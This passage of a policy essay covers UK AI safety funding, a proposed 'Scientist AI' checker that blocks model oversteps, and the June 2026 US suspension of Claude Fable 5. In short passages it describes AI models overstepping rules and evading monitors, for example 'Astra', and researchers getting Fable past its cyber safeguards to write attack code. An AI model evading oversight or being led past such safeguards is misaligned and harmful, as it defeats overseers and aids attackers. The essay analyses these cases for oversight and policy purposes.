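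Basic science can serve either trustworthiness or capability. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* mentions major investments in mathematics and computer science. Its examples of success, a system that detects railway faults and an atlas that helps doctors analyse brain scans, are useful but don't concern how AI systems behave. The Alignment Project's grants are more specific. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that they cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

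Talent doesn't seem to be the main shortage. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded about one in 13. Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, but some were probably worth funding.

Long-term funding is the weakest part. The average grant was about £450,000, enough for a small team for a few years. When the UK government announced the first grants in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher deciding whether to build a career in the subject would notice the change, so the date of the next round is a better test of the depth of commitment than the size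 of the first.

### Whether research can make up for a lead

Supporters of research depth claim that a country can produce trustworthy systems without leading in capability. Alternative designs are one reason to believe this. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, has a grant from the Alignment Project for "Scientist AI". This system would estimate how likely statements are to be true and explain its estimates, but would have no goals of its own. People could use it to check other models. For example, before a model opened a file, the checker would estimate the probability that doing so broke a rule, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high.

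The checker does only one task, so it might not need to be as capable as the model it checks, but it does need to recognise what the model is doing. Suppose it stops 95% of oversteps of a familiar kind and 50% of new ones. If ten of a model's 100 attempted oversteps are new, it stops about 90. If half of a stronger model's 100 attempts are new, the same checker stops only about 72. Its developers would then have to make the checker more capable just to keep the arrangement as safe as before.

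Evaluation is the other reason for optimism, and it has a longer record. Researchers at Princeton measured the reliability of 15 models they had not built. According to DSIT, AISI's free testing software, Inspect, has become an international reference point. A ministry can use such methods to test a model it wants to buy, whoever made it.

The main objection is that some failures appear only in the most capable models. Researchers who could study nothing stronger than GPT-5.5, for example, would have had no completed attacks like Astra's to examine. A safeguard they tested on weaker models might fail against Astra, which is better at evading monitors.

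A country with deep research can therefore produce methods, safeguards and evidence without leading in AI. That could be enough for the ministry's casework, where a model somewhat behind the frontier may do. The claim is weaker for frontier models, because researchers studying them need continuing access and most of the models belong to foreign companies. In June 2026 those researchers had reason to doubt how secure their access was.

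### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), a Reuters report, says a US official confirmed the order. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

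The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic says that less capable models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and officials may have had evidence they couldn't share.

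On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The company also trained a new filter, putting protection against misuse ahead of performance. It says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

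Suppose the ministry was outside the United States and had been giving Fable 500 tasks every working day. It would have had to handle about 6,000 tasks some other way, although the model's conduct had not changed and the ministry had done nothing wrong. No test of the model could have warned the ministry, because the failure was in the supply, which depended on another state.

The ministry can judge that state by competence and commitment, as it judges a model. Competence means weighing the evidence of a security risk correctly. Commitment means keeping to known rules, giving notice and limiting the harm to people who rely on the product. The government's speed could count in its favour, since it acted within days and lifted the order in under three weeks. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic says officials gave the company only verbal evidence.

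On Hawley's account, though, the United States broke no commitment to the ministry because it had made none. The ministry had relied on American supply without being promised it, as someone might rely on a colleague's leftover lunch. To have grounds for complaint next time, it would need an access agreement with notice periods and a stated reason for any suspension. In the meantime, it could keep a second model ready. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so customers who had chosen an older one kept their access.

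The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A foreign ministry can't assume it shares those interests. Bove also notes that the government could still turn off Anthropic's models whenever it sees fit. The president's government stopped a leading model in June, and in September he refused to put the brakes on AI, so his administration will slow down a company for national security but won't accept a slower pace for the whole industry.

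### Whether to build frontier models at any cost

The suspension strengthened the case for countries to build frontier models of their own. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, sets out the argument in its strongest form:

1. The best AI systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. No ally can rely on the United States for access to them.
3. So a country that wants to remain sovereign needs its own frontier AI, however high the costs.

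Leicht accepts the logic but questions the premises. He thinks models slightly behind the frontier may be enough, and Washington may prove more reliable than it looked in June. He presents the project as the only real protection if both premises hold.

In the interview, Leicht put the cost at about $500 billion over four years and expected it to rise by $100 billion for every six months of delay. A group of allied democracies could afford that, but he knew of no treasury that would agree to it. The project would also need about three million advanced chips, which the United States could refuse to sell, so countries trying to end their dependence on the United States would still need its cooperation to start. He thinks the project probably won't happen and prefers a division of labour, in which allies offer American companies data centres and industrial strengths in return for equal access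 to their models.

One reply is that countries should pool their bargaining power before paying for a model. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* proposes that countries controlling scarce inputs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory, form a coalition and use those inputs to negotiate for frontier access. The Netherlands has gained little from its position alone because the United States can apply pressure through trade and security, but a coalition might withstand more. The coalition could break up if Washington made separate deals with its members, though Leicht's project has the same weakness and costs far more to try. If the bargaining failed, the coalition could still build a model.

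Brookings recommends that middle powers share large training runs, computing power and testing, and specialise in uses such as hospitals, railways and power grids. Buyers in these areas care about reliability and legal control as well as price, so trustworthiness would be a selling point. Brookings expects the effort to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, a similar order of cost to Leicht's project. Unlike in Leicht's project, part of the money would buy something useful even if the coalition never reached the frontier.

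*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, also concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models because a European frontier project would be so expensive. *Against Comparative Advantage* explains that specializing in something else doesn't make up for a gap in capability in national security and other competitive fields, where even a small gap can leave a country exposed. How serious that is depends on Leicht's first premise. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* points out that the stakes fall for many countries if open models and those just behind the leaders stay competitive.

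A ministry that handles benefit claims can usually tolerate a model a few months behind the frontier, but not a sudden suspension of access, so it has more to gain from a guaranteed supply and a second model than from a national champion. A frontier model built by its own government would be harder for a foreign state to switch off, but the ministry would still have to find out whether the model opened closed files. Leicht's $500 billion is over a thousand times what DSIT originally planned to spend on AISI in four years. A government committed to such a project could add testing on AISI's scale for well under 1% of the cost, and would have little excuse for leaving it out.
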